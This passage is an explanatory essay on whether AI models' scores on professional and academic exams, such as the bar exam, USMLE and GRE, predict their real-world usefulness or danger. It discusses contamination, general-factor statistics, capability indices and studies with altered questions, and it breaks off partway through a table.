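# Do professional exam scores predict the economic value and danger of AI systems?

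## How AI systems came to be measured by professional exams

A credential exam is a test that people take to earn a licence, certificate or degree. In the United States, future lawyers take a bar exam, future doctors take the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and graduate students take course finals. Since late 2022, researchers and AI companies have given such exams to large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own, and have published the scores beside those of human candidates. The results drew attention well beyond computer science because passing the bar exam is an achievement that anyone can understand. Many people took it to mean that a machine could now do a lawyer's work or take a lawyer's job. In fields such as biology, similar scores raised the fear that anyone could now get an expert's knowledge.

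### What the exams contain and what a pass permits

In 2023, 41 US jurisdictions used the Uniform Bar Exam. Half of the score comes from multiple-choice questions, 30% from essays and 20% from two practical tasks, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Uniform Bar Examination (UBE)*. The multiple-choice part lasts six hours and has 200 questions with four options each. Of these, 25 are unscored trial questions that candidates cannot tell from the rest, according to *Preparing for the MBE* by the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which develops the exam. Candidates have 30 minutes for each essay and 90 minutes for each practical task, which is set in a realistic situation. The practical tasks test skills such as analyzing facts, resolving ethical dilemmas and managing a legal task, according to NCBE. Each jurisdiction grades its own candidates' written work. NCBE then rescales those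 grades to the multiple-choice results and reports a total out of 400. Pass marks currently range from 260 to 270, according to NCBE's list.

The Uniform Bar Examination is being replaced. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions took its successor in July 2026. NCBE scores the new exam on a scale of 500 to 750, and the old one will not be offered after February 2028. There will then be no new human scores to compare with AI scores out of 400.

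Applicants must meet other requirements besides passing the bar exam before they can advise and represent clients as lawyers in a jurisdiction. They ordinarily need a law degree and, almost everywhere, an acceptable score on a separate ethics test. Examiners then look into each applicant's character and fitness. The American Bar Association's *Bar Exams* justifies this inquiry by the harm that a licensed lawyer can do.

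Doctors in the United States take their licensing exam, the USMLE, in steps over several years of training. USMLE's *Test Delivery Software Updates for Step 2 CK and Step 1* (2026) lists 280 multiple-choice questions for Step 1, which covers the sciences behind medicine, and 316 for Step 2, which covers the clinical knowledge needed to treat patients under supervision. Step 3 covers practice without supervision. It takes two days and has up to 412 multiple-choice questions, plus 13 or 14 simulated cases that USMLE's *Exam Resources* lists for the second day. Until 2020, candidates also took a hands-on exam in which they examined actors who played patients. The sponsors suspended it during the COVID-19 pandemic, and USMLE (2021) announced that they had dropped plans to bring it back. The remaining exams all run on computers, which makes them far easier to give to a language model and leaves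 a trainee's supervisors to judge bedside skill.

Every state medical board requires at least one year of residency, the supervised training that follows medical school, and some require two or three. Boards also require a medical degree and check each applicant's physical, mental and moral fitness, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Licensure*. The licence covers the general practice of medicine and is not limited to a specialty.

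Graduate education has no single exam of this sort. A professor writes the final for a course, and a pass earns credit towards a degree but doesn't permit the student to work in a profession. AI developers have also used the LSAT, which is for law school admission, and the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which covers verbal reasoning, quantitative reasoning and essay writing. These admissions tests help universities choose students and don't license anyone either.

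### How a model sits an exam

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company tested GPT-4 on recent official exam papers and on practice papers that it bought. For multiple-choice questions, the staff wrote a prompt, the text that the model receives, containing several solved questions with explained answers, followed by the new question. The model wrote its own explanation, and the staff took its choice of letter from that. They refined this method on one exam paper, then ran a second paper once for the score.

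For essay questions, the model received the question as a plain instruction and produced a single answer, which one or two contractors with experience grading such essays marked. If a free-response question included a diagram, a person described the diagram in words. OpenAI's collaborators at Casetext, a legal AI company, and at Stanford's CodeX centre ran the bar exam.

A score obtained this way depends on both the model and the testing procedure. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) tested an earlier OpenAI model on 107 sample exams under different prompts and settings, an option no human candidate has.

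Turning raw marks into a human percentile takes two more steps. The first converts the marks to the exam's own scale. GPT-4 answered 82.5% of the GRE's quantitative questions correctly, which the conversion formula turns into a score of 163 out of 170 (0.825 × 40 + 130). The second step compares that score with the published scores of human candidates, which puts GPT-4 at about the 80th percentile. Some scales are too coarse to give a single percentile. On the Advanced Placement (AP) biology exam, which US secondary-school students take for university credit, GPT-4 earned the top grade of 5. Since 15% of students earn that grade, OpenAI could place the model only between the 85th and 100th percentiles.

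The percentile also depends on the comparison group. The Uniform Bar Exam is given each February and July, and many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July. According to The Bar Examiner, 8.6% of February candidates scored 300 or more in 2023, compared with 31.5% of July candidates. The scale is meant to make scores from the two months comparable, so the gap mainly reflects differences between the candidates. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts how GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam was later disputed for this reason.

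Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, also complicates exam scores, because the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI checked GPT-4's exams for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character strings from each question. It then rescored each exam without the matching questions and reported the lower of the two results. The check found no bar exam questions, but it flagged 39% of the LSAT and all of the GRE's writing prompts. Contamination did not obviously raise scores. On the LSAT, GPT-4 did better on the clean questions (84%) than on the flagged ones (64%). Still, the search would miss reworded questions, and outsiders cannot repeat it because OpenAI has not released the data.

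### From the exam table to saturation

At the end of 2022, the leading models were still failing. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* reported that GPT-3.5, the generation behind the first ChatGPT, trailed human candidates by about 17% on the multiple-choice part and did not pass. But when the model's first choice was wrong, its second choice was right more often than chance would explain, which hinted at the improvement to come.

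OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its technical report listed 34 rows of results on exams, parts of exams and coding tests. A selection appears below. None of the 34 rows covered the USMLE, and the closest equivalent was a self-assessment programme for practising doctors.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th) |
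| LSAT | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| GRE quantitative | 147 of 170 (about 25th) | 163 of 170 (about 80th) |
| GRE verbal | 154 of 170 (about 63rd) | 169 of 170 (about 99th) |
| GRE writing | 4 of 6 (about 54th) | 4 of 6 (about 54th) |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 53% | 75% |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) | 2 of 5 (8th to 22nd) |
| Codeforces programming contests | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

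GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a bar exam but in the bottom quarter on school-level English literature, a combination that would be unlikely in a person. In its summary, OpenAI called the model "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

The bar result was the one people remembered. On 15 March 2023 the Illinois Institute of Technology, where one of the researchers behind the bar test taught law, published a press release titled *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. It gave the score as 297, one point below OpenAI's figure, and described it as proof that an AI program "can perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans", though the evidence was an exam rather than legal work. Some of the coverage was more careful. Semafor's *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* reported the 90th percentile but also the lack of any progress on writing. In *Stop Judging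 AI Using Human Exams*, the learning scientist Jeremy Roschelle complained that headlines about ChatGPT beating students on law school tests encouraged readers to think the system was as competent as a law student.

Exam-style questions were by then standard in AI research. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU (2020) has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. GPQA (2023) has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard for non-specialists even with a search engine. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 38.2% reused human exams or earlier datasets, while fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Convenience surely explains part of this, since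 an exam already has questions and known answers.

Such question sets eventually become saturated, meaning that leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, up from 70.0% for GPT-3.5, and 96.3% on a set of grade-school science questions, where its successors could gain less than four points. Bean and colleagues described standard benchmarks as quickly becoming saturated, and by 2026 both MMLU and GPQA were. A saturated test can still show that a model meets a threshold, but not which of two models is better or how far either exceeds the threshold.

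### What a score might predict

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Suppose a child who is still learning English takes an arithmetic test made up of long word problems. A low mark may reflect the child's reading, in which case the test has poor construct validity as a measure of arithmetic. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) explains their view that there is reason to trust a measure when it correlates with measures of other abilities as theory predicts.

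Predictive validity is how well test scores predict an outcome outside the test. A driving test has it if people who pass with few faults later have fewer accidents. A test can have predictive validity without measuring what it is meant to measure, and vice versa. In a primary school, for example, shoe size predicts reading level fairly well because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it does not measure reading.

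For AI systems, it matters which outcome an exam score is meant to predict. One possibility is performance on real tasks. An exam question states the relevant facts and has an answer the examiners already know, while a client's or patient's problem comes without either. Finding out whether a model can do legal or medical work requires giving it that work and having qualified people judge the result, or studying what happens when professionals use it on the job.

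Measuring labour substitution, the replacement of human work by AI, requires different evidence, drawn from hiring, employment, hours and pay. A model might draft contracts as well as any lawyer without displacing any lawyers if only licence holders may sign the final version, if checking a draft takes as long as writing one, or if lower prices bring in more clients. Conversely, an employer who accepts mediocre work may cut staff long before a model matches their performance.

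A dangerous capability is one that could materially help cause large-scale harm, for example through biology or hacking. A high score on a biology exam shows knowledge, but an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and a way around the model's refusals. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more people achieve with an AI system than without it, and no exam that a model sits alone can capture that. OpenAI assessed GPT-4's dangers by having more than 50 outside experts, in fields that included cybersecurity and biological risk, probe the model directly, rather than relying on its exam scores.

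People hold roughly three views about these inferences. Some think exam scores track a general ability, so a model that improves on exams tends to improve at much else. Others think exams made for people measure something else in models, so the scores may be much less informative about models than about people. Still others think AI's impact depends mostly on things that no exam tests, however well exams measure what they are meant to measure.

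## The view that exam scores track a general ability

AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, including tests of quite different subjects. The case for taking exam scores seriously rests on this pattern. If it extends to work, a model's bar exam score is evidence about how well it would do tasks very unlike the exam, much as a pupil's mark in physics is some guide to how they will do in history.

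Charles Spearman observed a similar pattern in people in 1904. Their scores on very different mental tests correlated positively, and he proposed "general intelligence" as the explanation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the later research, in which psychologists typically find a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across many different tests. This factor strongly predicts job performance. If AI models also have a general factor, and exams measure it, then exam scores could be similarly useful.

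### How closely scores move together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on 15 benchmarks. For each pair of benchmarks, it ranked the models that had taken both tests and measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median across all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in mathematics is therefore almost as good a guide to its rank on a coding test as its rank on another coding test would be. The figures for individual pairs are rough, because for some pairs only about five models had taken both tests.

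Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used this pattern to predict benchmark scores. They collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though more than three-quarters of the possible scores were missing. They then hid some of the scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Five benchmarks were enough to predict a model's other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. Three of the five are sets of exam-style questions: GPQA, a harder version of MMLU, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields. The others are programming contests and a set of visual puzzles. Changing the software that runs a benchmark can move a score by more than five points, so there was little room for better predictions. For 27 newly released models, the method had a median error of 4.83 points, using five of each model's own scores and no other data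 from after its release.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos mention that scores on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in software projects, closely follow scores on the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong secondary-school students in the United States. AIME results therefore help predict how well a model repairs code, even though the exam contains no code.

However, every score in these tables comes from a benchmark, so the correlations only show that exam scores predict results on other tests that people could write and grade. Extending them to a client's or patient's problem requires assuming that the relationship also holds there.

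### From correlations to a general factor

Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses a table of scores into a few numbers per model. For a class with marks in physics, chemistry and history, PCA gives each subject a weight and adds up each student's weighted marks. It chooses the weights that spread the students out most widely, subject to a limit on the weights' overall size. This weighted sum is the first component. If good students tend to be good at everything, the weights are all positive and similar, and the first component is close to an overall mark. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the variation the first one missed. In this class it might have positive weights for the two sciences and a negative weight for history, which would separate students who are stronger in science from those who are stronger in history.

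The size of the first component follows from the correlations. If k tests correlate with one another at r and count equally, the first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variation. With five tests and a correlation of 0.71, that is 77%. With no correlation, it would be 20%. A large first component therefore summarizes the high correlations without adding evidence to them, and it does not explain why the tests correlate.

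In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variation in scores. GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, had the highest weight on it at 0.30, followed by a coding benchmark at 0.29 and a mock version of the AIME at 0.28. The hardest tier of an advanced mathematics benchmark had 0.19. Multiple-choice science questions evidently contribute to this component about as much as a coding test does. When Epoch AI ran the same analysis on random numbers to see what chance would produce, the first component stood out from chance, and of the others only the second came close. Epoch's analyst filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar models, which may make the tests look more alike than they are.

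Other researchers find a general factor too, but its size depends on which models and tests they include. In one of the stronger results, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributed 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks to a single factor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos needed two factors to explain more than 90%. In *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), reaching 90% took two, six or eight components, depending on the table of scores.

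In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 openly available models. They found a strong general factor that rose steadily with model size. They then adjusted the ranking for differences such as who had submitted a model and how that person had tuned it. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% kept its place. Scores of this kind therefore separate strong models from weak ones well enough, but are much less reliable for ranking the very top models, which are the ones buyers and journalists look at.

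Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for model size, because bigger models do better on everything and this looks like a general ability in the statistics. The objection matters less for prediction, since an exam score still predicts legal work if size also makes models better at that work. It matters more for construct validity, because a small model trained heavily on exam questions could match a big model's score without having its other strengths.

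### The effect of release dates

A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost any test. This alone produces high correlations between test scores when a table covers many years, just as shoe size correlates with reading level in a primary school because both increase with age. Epoch AI warns of this in its own figures.

Krakauer tested how much of the general factor remains after removing the effect of time, using 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, including MMLU and GPQA. For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date explained between 47% (school arithmetic problems) and 72% (GPQA) of the variation in scores. Yet removing its effect lowered the average correlation between benchmarks only from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation explained by the first component from 90%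 to 77%. Models that scored well for their date on one test usually did so on the others. The sample is small, and a straight line probably doesn't remove all of the effect of time, since the top scores on MMLU and GPQA rose along a curve.

Krakauer's paper takes its title from a second result. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a decline. The lower figure may also be partly due to range restriction. Correlations weaken when test-takers have similar scores, and the newer models were bunched near the top of some of these tests.

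How much release dates matter depends on what the score is used for. A law firm choosing between two models from the same month needs the correlation among models released around the same time, which is lower and less certain. Someone who wants to know whether next year's models will be better at untested work can use the higher correlation across models from different dates, but much of that prediction could be made from the release date alone.

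### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Old and new models are hard to compare directly because benchmarks saturate and few models take the same ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale by combining scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. Suppose one model has taken tests A and B, and another has taken B and C. The two models can be compared by their scores on B, which also helps show whether A is harder than C. With enough overlaps like this, all the models and tests can be placed on the same scale.

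Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Scores on two equally difficult benchmarks can rise at very different rates. As ECI increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a gentle slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a steep slope.

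Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because results near the ends of the curve hardly distinguish one model from another. On a saturated test such as GPQA, another point for a leading model is very weak evidence about anything else. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

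*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, compared an early version of it with results on agentic tasks, in which a model must use tools over many steps instead of answering one question. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people take. The capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA alone accounted for 75%, which is a lot for a multiple-choice science test. SWE-bench Verified is much more like METR's tasks than GPQA is, but it predicted METR's results worse than guessing the average would have, though this may be an accident of sparse data. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%. METR's results reach back to 2019, so release dates surely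 inflate these figures as well.

Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe what a model can do. Epoch AI notes that a specialised model may get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field, and that developers can raise a score by training for particular benchmarks. It also treats the scale as linear, so that ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The essay *General capability* disputes this because, as with IQ, the size of each step comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. The index's main set contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so the general score is at best indirect evidence about whether a model can hack. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that the organisation had to add 34 such tests to produce a separate cyber score.

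### Why the scores go together

Epoch's analysis of the components describes two worlds that would produce much the same table of scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model's performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers must improve each one separately. Scores rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers can afford to work on all the abilities at once.

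The two worlds differ in how well exam scores predict performance on tasks that nobody has tested. Suppose a new model does much better on law exams. In a deep world, this would be a good reason to expect it to negotiate settlements better too, even if its developer had never considered negotiation. In a contingent world, it would negotiate better only if the developer had also worked on that, so exam scores would be a poor guide to any job that developers had neglected. The view that exams track a general ability can be right only if the world is at least partly deep.

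Some AI systems have had a single narrow skill, while others have had more general ability. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

The second component in Epoch's analysis is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. It has positive weights on tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, hence the "Claudiness" of the title. Their maker, Anthropic, has concentrated on coding agents, and that extra effort had not made the models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the strength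 in software had lasted, but that the mathematics scores of two of the newest Claude models were within one point of their general scores. The gap may have closed because Anthropic worked on mathematics or because its models became better in general, and the scores don't show which.

A more direct test is to try models on something their developers are unlikely to have trained them for. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch keeps secret. They also write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results favour the view that scores track a general ability, although unfamiliar puzzles are still much closer to what developers train on than a negotiation would be. However, models have shown little sign of improving at a long strategy board game by playing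 it repeatedly, as a capable person would. In August 2026, Epoch AI still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question.

### Four abilities instead of one

These correlations all compare models with one another. A credential exam invites a comparison between a model and people, for which a general factor is much less useful. Most people get nearly full marks on simple visual puzzles and do no better than chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both.

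The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab first added groups of people to Epoch's single scale. It cautioned that a model at "domain expert" level on that scale had matched experts' accuracy only on the closed-ended questions in the benchmarks. In September 2026 the lab published a version with four scales. Every model and each of nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, has four ability scores. Every benchmark has four weights for how much it depends on each ability. The formula adds up the weighted abilities, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. It also accounts for guessing, so the expected score on a four-option test never falls below 25%.

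The lab named the scales after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

| Scale | Typical benchmarks | Leading models at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, biology and chemistry knowledge tests, advanced mathematics | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software tasks, real freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
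| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | About level with skilled generalists, below experts |
| Legacy QA | Older question sets | Unknown, because nobody had run these tests on them |

Capable people working outside their own specialty, such as PhD holders answering questions in another science, scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below chance. Specialists scored 81.2% and the best model scored 94.6%. The gap between specialists and the best model was wider on a chemistry knowledge test, where specialists scored 43.3% and the best model scored 80.9%.

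The lab estimates that every model since 2023 was above the human groups on the science scale, including models that plainly could not do a scientist's job, so these results do not mean that models had become better scientists than the specialists. The lab concludes that these benchmarks mostly reward recall across a whole field, whereas a person knows one part of it well. The lab's data include no bar exam or medical licensing exam, but multiple-choice tests of professional knowledge presumably have more in common with the science scale than with long agentic tasks. If so, a model could score well above experts on an exam but only match a generalist at the work.

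There may still be a general factor among models, so that a model high on one scale is usually high on the others. But four scales predicted held-out scores far better than one did, which is good evidence that a single number leaves out something important when the comparison includes people.

The exact positions are much less certain. Only 6% of the score table has entries, and the average model or human group has about six scores. With so little data, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of abilities. The lab got a consistent set only after assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a model family probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups lower than the other six did, mainly on the agentic scale, where the human scores come from a handful of measurements. In those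 four runs, models were close to passing every human group at agentic work. Both placements fit the scores equally well, and the lab thinks testing more people on agentic tasks would be the best way to choose between them.

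## The view that exams made for people measure something else in models

In results like the Policy Lab's, models outranked experts but could not do those experts' jobs. Some researchers take this as a sign that exam-style tests do not work on models. They argue that an exam is informative about a person largely because of what examiners already know about people, and that much of this knowledge does not apply to a language model.

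Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an article in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They warned that GPT-4's training data might have included the exam questions. Their deeper concern was that models solve problems differently from people, so even a model that hadn't seen the questions might pass an exam without the skills a person needs to pass it.

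### From a few questions to a whole job

Suppose a French teacher tests pupils on 50 of the 2,000 words on the syllabus. A pupil who gets 45 right probably knows about 1,800 of the 2,000. The pupil can probably also order a meal in French, because pupils who know that many words have usually spent years in lessons where they had to speak. Someone who had memorized a dictionary would get all 50 right. The teacher could safely conclude that this person knows the other 1,950 words, but not that they can order a meal.

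The test theorist Michael Kane uses "generalization" for inferring from a test score how someone would do on similar questions, and "extrapolation" for inferring how they would do outside the test. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models* (García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. With a bar exam, for example, generalization means using a model's score to predict how it would do on other bar questions, and extrapolation means using the score to predict how it would do at legal work.

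It is easier to extrapolate from a person's exam score than from a model's because people's abilities come in familiar combinations, and examiners can leave out whatever every candidate knows. The computer scientist Ernest Davis gave VentureBeat the example that every animal is born, lives for a while and dies. A biology exam may have no question that depends on this, but anyone who runs a barnyard needs to understand it. A model could have gaps in this sort of background knowledge that no exam would reveal.

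Examiners also assume that candidates cannot memorize vast collections of text related to the questions, and that a candidate who answers one question correctly could answer a very similar one. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell argues in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (2023) that neither assumption is yet appropriate for AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor add that professional exams, especially the bar exam, give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are hard to test in a standardized way. Language models are strongest in knowledge, so the exams would overstate their abilities even if every question were new.

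Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, put the argument in statistical terms. The developers of a psychological test try out their questions on a sample of the people it is meant for, and keep the questions that track the trait they want to measure. A common model of the answers is

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is a person's score on question i, and ξ is the person's level of the trait. The loading λ_i sets how strongly the score rises with the trait, α_i is the question's baseline, and ε_i is noise. Scores from two groups are comparable only if each question has the same α and λ in both, a condition called measurement invariance. For example, pupils who had never seen cricket would score worse on a maths problem about it than equally able classmates who had, so the problem would have a lower α for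 them. Test developers estimate these values from people, and Sühr and colleagues object that users of the tests assume the same values for language models.

The clearest example offered for this view is a personality test. Answers run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and human averages on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66. The test balances statements such as "I am outgoing" with opposites such as "I am quiet", and reverses the scoring for the opposites. A model that strongly agrees with everything therefore gets (5 + 1)/2 = 3, close to the human average, without having anything like a personality. Some fairly large models seem to answer this way.

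The example is much weaker as an argument about credential exams, because exam questions have correct answers. A model can get an average personality score by giving the same answer every time, but it can't score 95% on a multiple-choice exam that way. It must have some method of finding the right answers, and the dispute is over whether that method would also work on a client's or a patient's problem.

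Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, complain that developers assemble medical benchmarks arbitrarily from licensing exam questions, then use the results to support claims that a model reasons like a physician. But they think researchers can check whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to. They checked popular medical benchmarks using real clinical data and report significant gaps.

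### Questions that models may have seen

The best early evidence of contamination came from programming contests. The engineer Horace He noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none out of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tested GPT-4 on problems from different weeks of 2021. It regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September, and its training data ended that month. Given only a problem's title, it could link to the contest the problem came from.

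OpenAI's published Codeforces result used recent problems, so this memorization did not inflate it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their notes that the bar exam was probably also new, and that a separate study of GPT-4 on the USMLE used questions behind a paywall. So the two results that most worried lawyers and doctors were among the least exposed to contamination.

Questions from public medical benchmarks are more likely to appear in training data. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, which found that 99% of the test questions had eight-word overlaps with a large public training corpus. An eight-word overlap doesn't prove that a model has memorized the answer, and AI companies' own training data may differ from the public corpus. But a high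 MedQA score is poor evidence of how a model handles new questions.

The size of contamination's effect on scores is harder to establish. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained the correct answer and much of the question's wording. They estimate that contamination adds about four points to scores, but this figure is largely assumed, because they calculate it by multiplying accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by a fixed 0.4.

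Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a subtler kind of contamination, which writing new questions would not remove. Any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than either resembles a lawyer's work, so training on any exam questions could raise a model's exam score more than its usefulness. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2025), Mitchell uses the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term for this, "approximate retrieval": a model pieces together an answer from similar questions without having the general ability that the test is for. Human candidates also practise on old papers, but none can read all of them and everything written about them.

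### Altered questions

If a model relies on familiar wording, it should do worse when someone changes the wording but not the problem. To test this, Mitchell took a business school exam question on which the professor had given ChatGPT an A+ and wrote a new question about the same concept. ChatGPT's answer to the new question was incoherent. A reader of AI Snake Oil later gave the new question to GPT-4, which answered it correctly every time.

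In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of the questions. A model that works out the answer should still be able to rule out the remaining options, but one that relies on recognizing a familiar answer no longer has it among the choices.

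| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 62% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93% | 59% | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 49% | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

Scores fell least for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two models tested that reason at length before answering. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. Such reasoning has since become standard, so current models would probably lose less than most of these did. Bedi and colleagues also did not test people on the altered questions. People would presumably do worse on them too, since ruling out every other option is harder than recognizing the right one. It therefore isn't clear how much of the drop is specific to models.

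Mitchell and Martha Lewis did include people in a similar experiment with letter puzzles. In one of the original puzzles, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change pqrs in the same way. The altered versions used an alphabet with some letters in a different order, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. This is stronger evidence of a difference between models and people, although the puzzles are very different from a professional exam and the models are now old.

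Reddy and Karmakar reworded 100 MMLU questions and tested six models. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the new version described a question's main subject without naming it, though GPT-4o's score did not fall. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing, but it scored 93% on the unaltered medical questions in the study by Bedi and colleagues. The most likely explanation is a fault in the scoring, which makes the averages hard to trust.

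*The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), from Microsoft Research, tested six models on six benchmarks of medical questions that come with images. The models often answered correctly even without the image, changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt, and gave convincing but wrong explanations. This appears to be the preprint of a *Nature Medicine* paper that the cardiologist Eric Topol announced on 26 June 2026. Topol (2026) lists GPT-5, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were released in 2024 and 2025, among the models tested. However, the preprint warns that newer models may be as brittle as older ones or more so, despite their higher scores.

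The result about missing images also holds for slightly later models. García-Hidalgo and colleagues gave models 24 questions from Spanish nursing and pharmacy exams without their images. The models got 71% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A model's score on image questions evidently doesn't measure how well it reads images, though a good student might also answer some of these questions from the text alone.

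### What people and models find hard

García-Hidalgo and colleagues left the questions unaltered and compared which ones people and models got wrong. Spain uses four parallel multiple-choice exams to rank applicants for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The researchers gave all 839 valid questions from the January 2026 exams to GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and to Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5. They tested each with a neutral prompt and an expert prompt, making 12 configurations. GPT-5.2 at high effort had the best overall score, 94.8%.

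| Exam | Questions | Best model score | Average candidate, on questions attempted | Correlation between human and model difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 99.5% | 67.7% | 0.30 |
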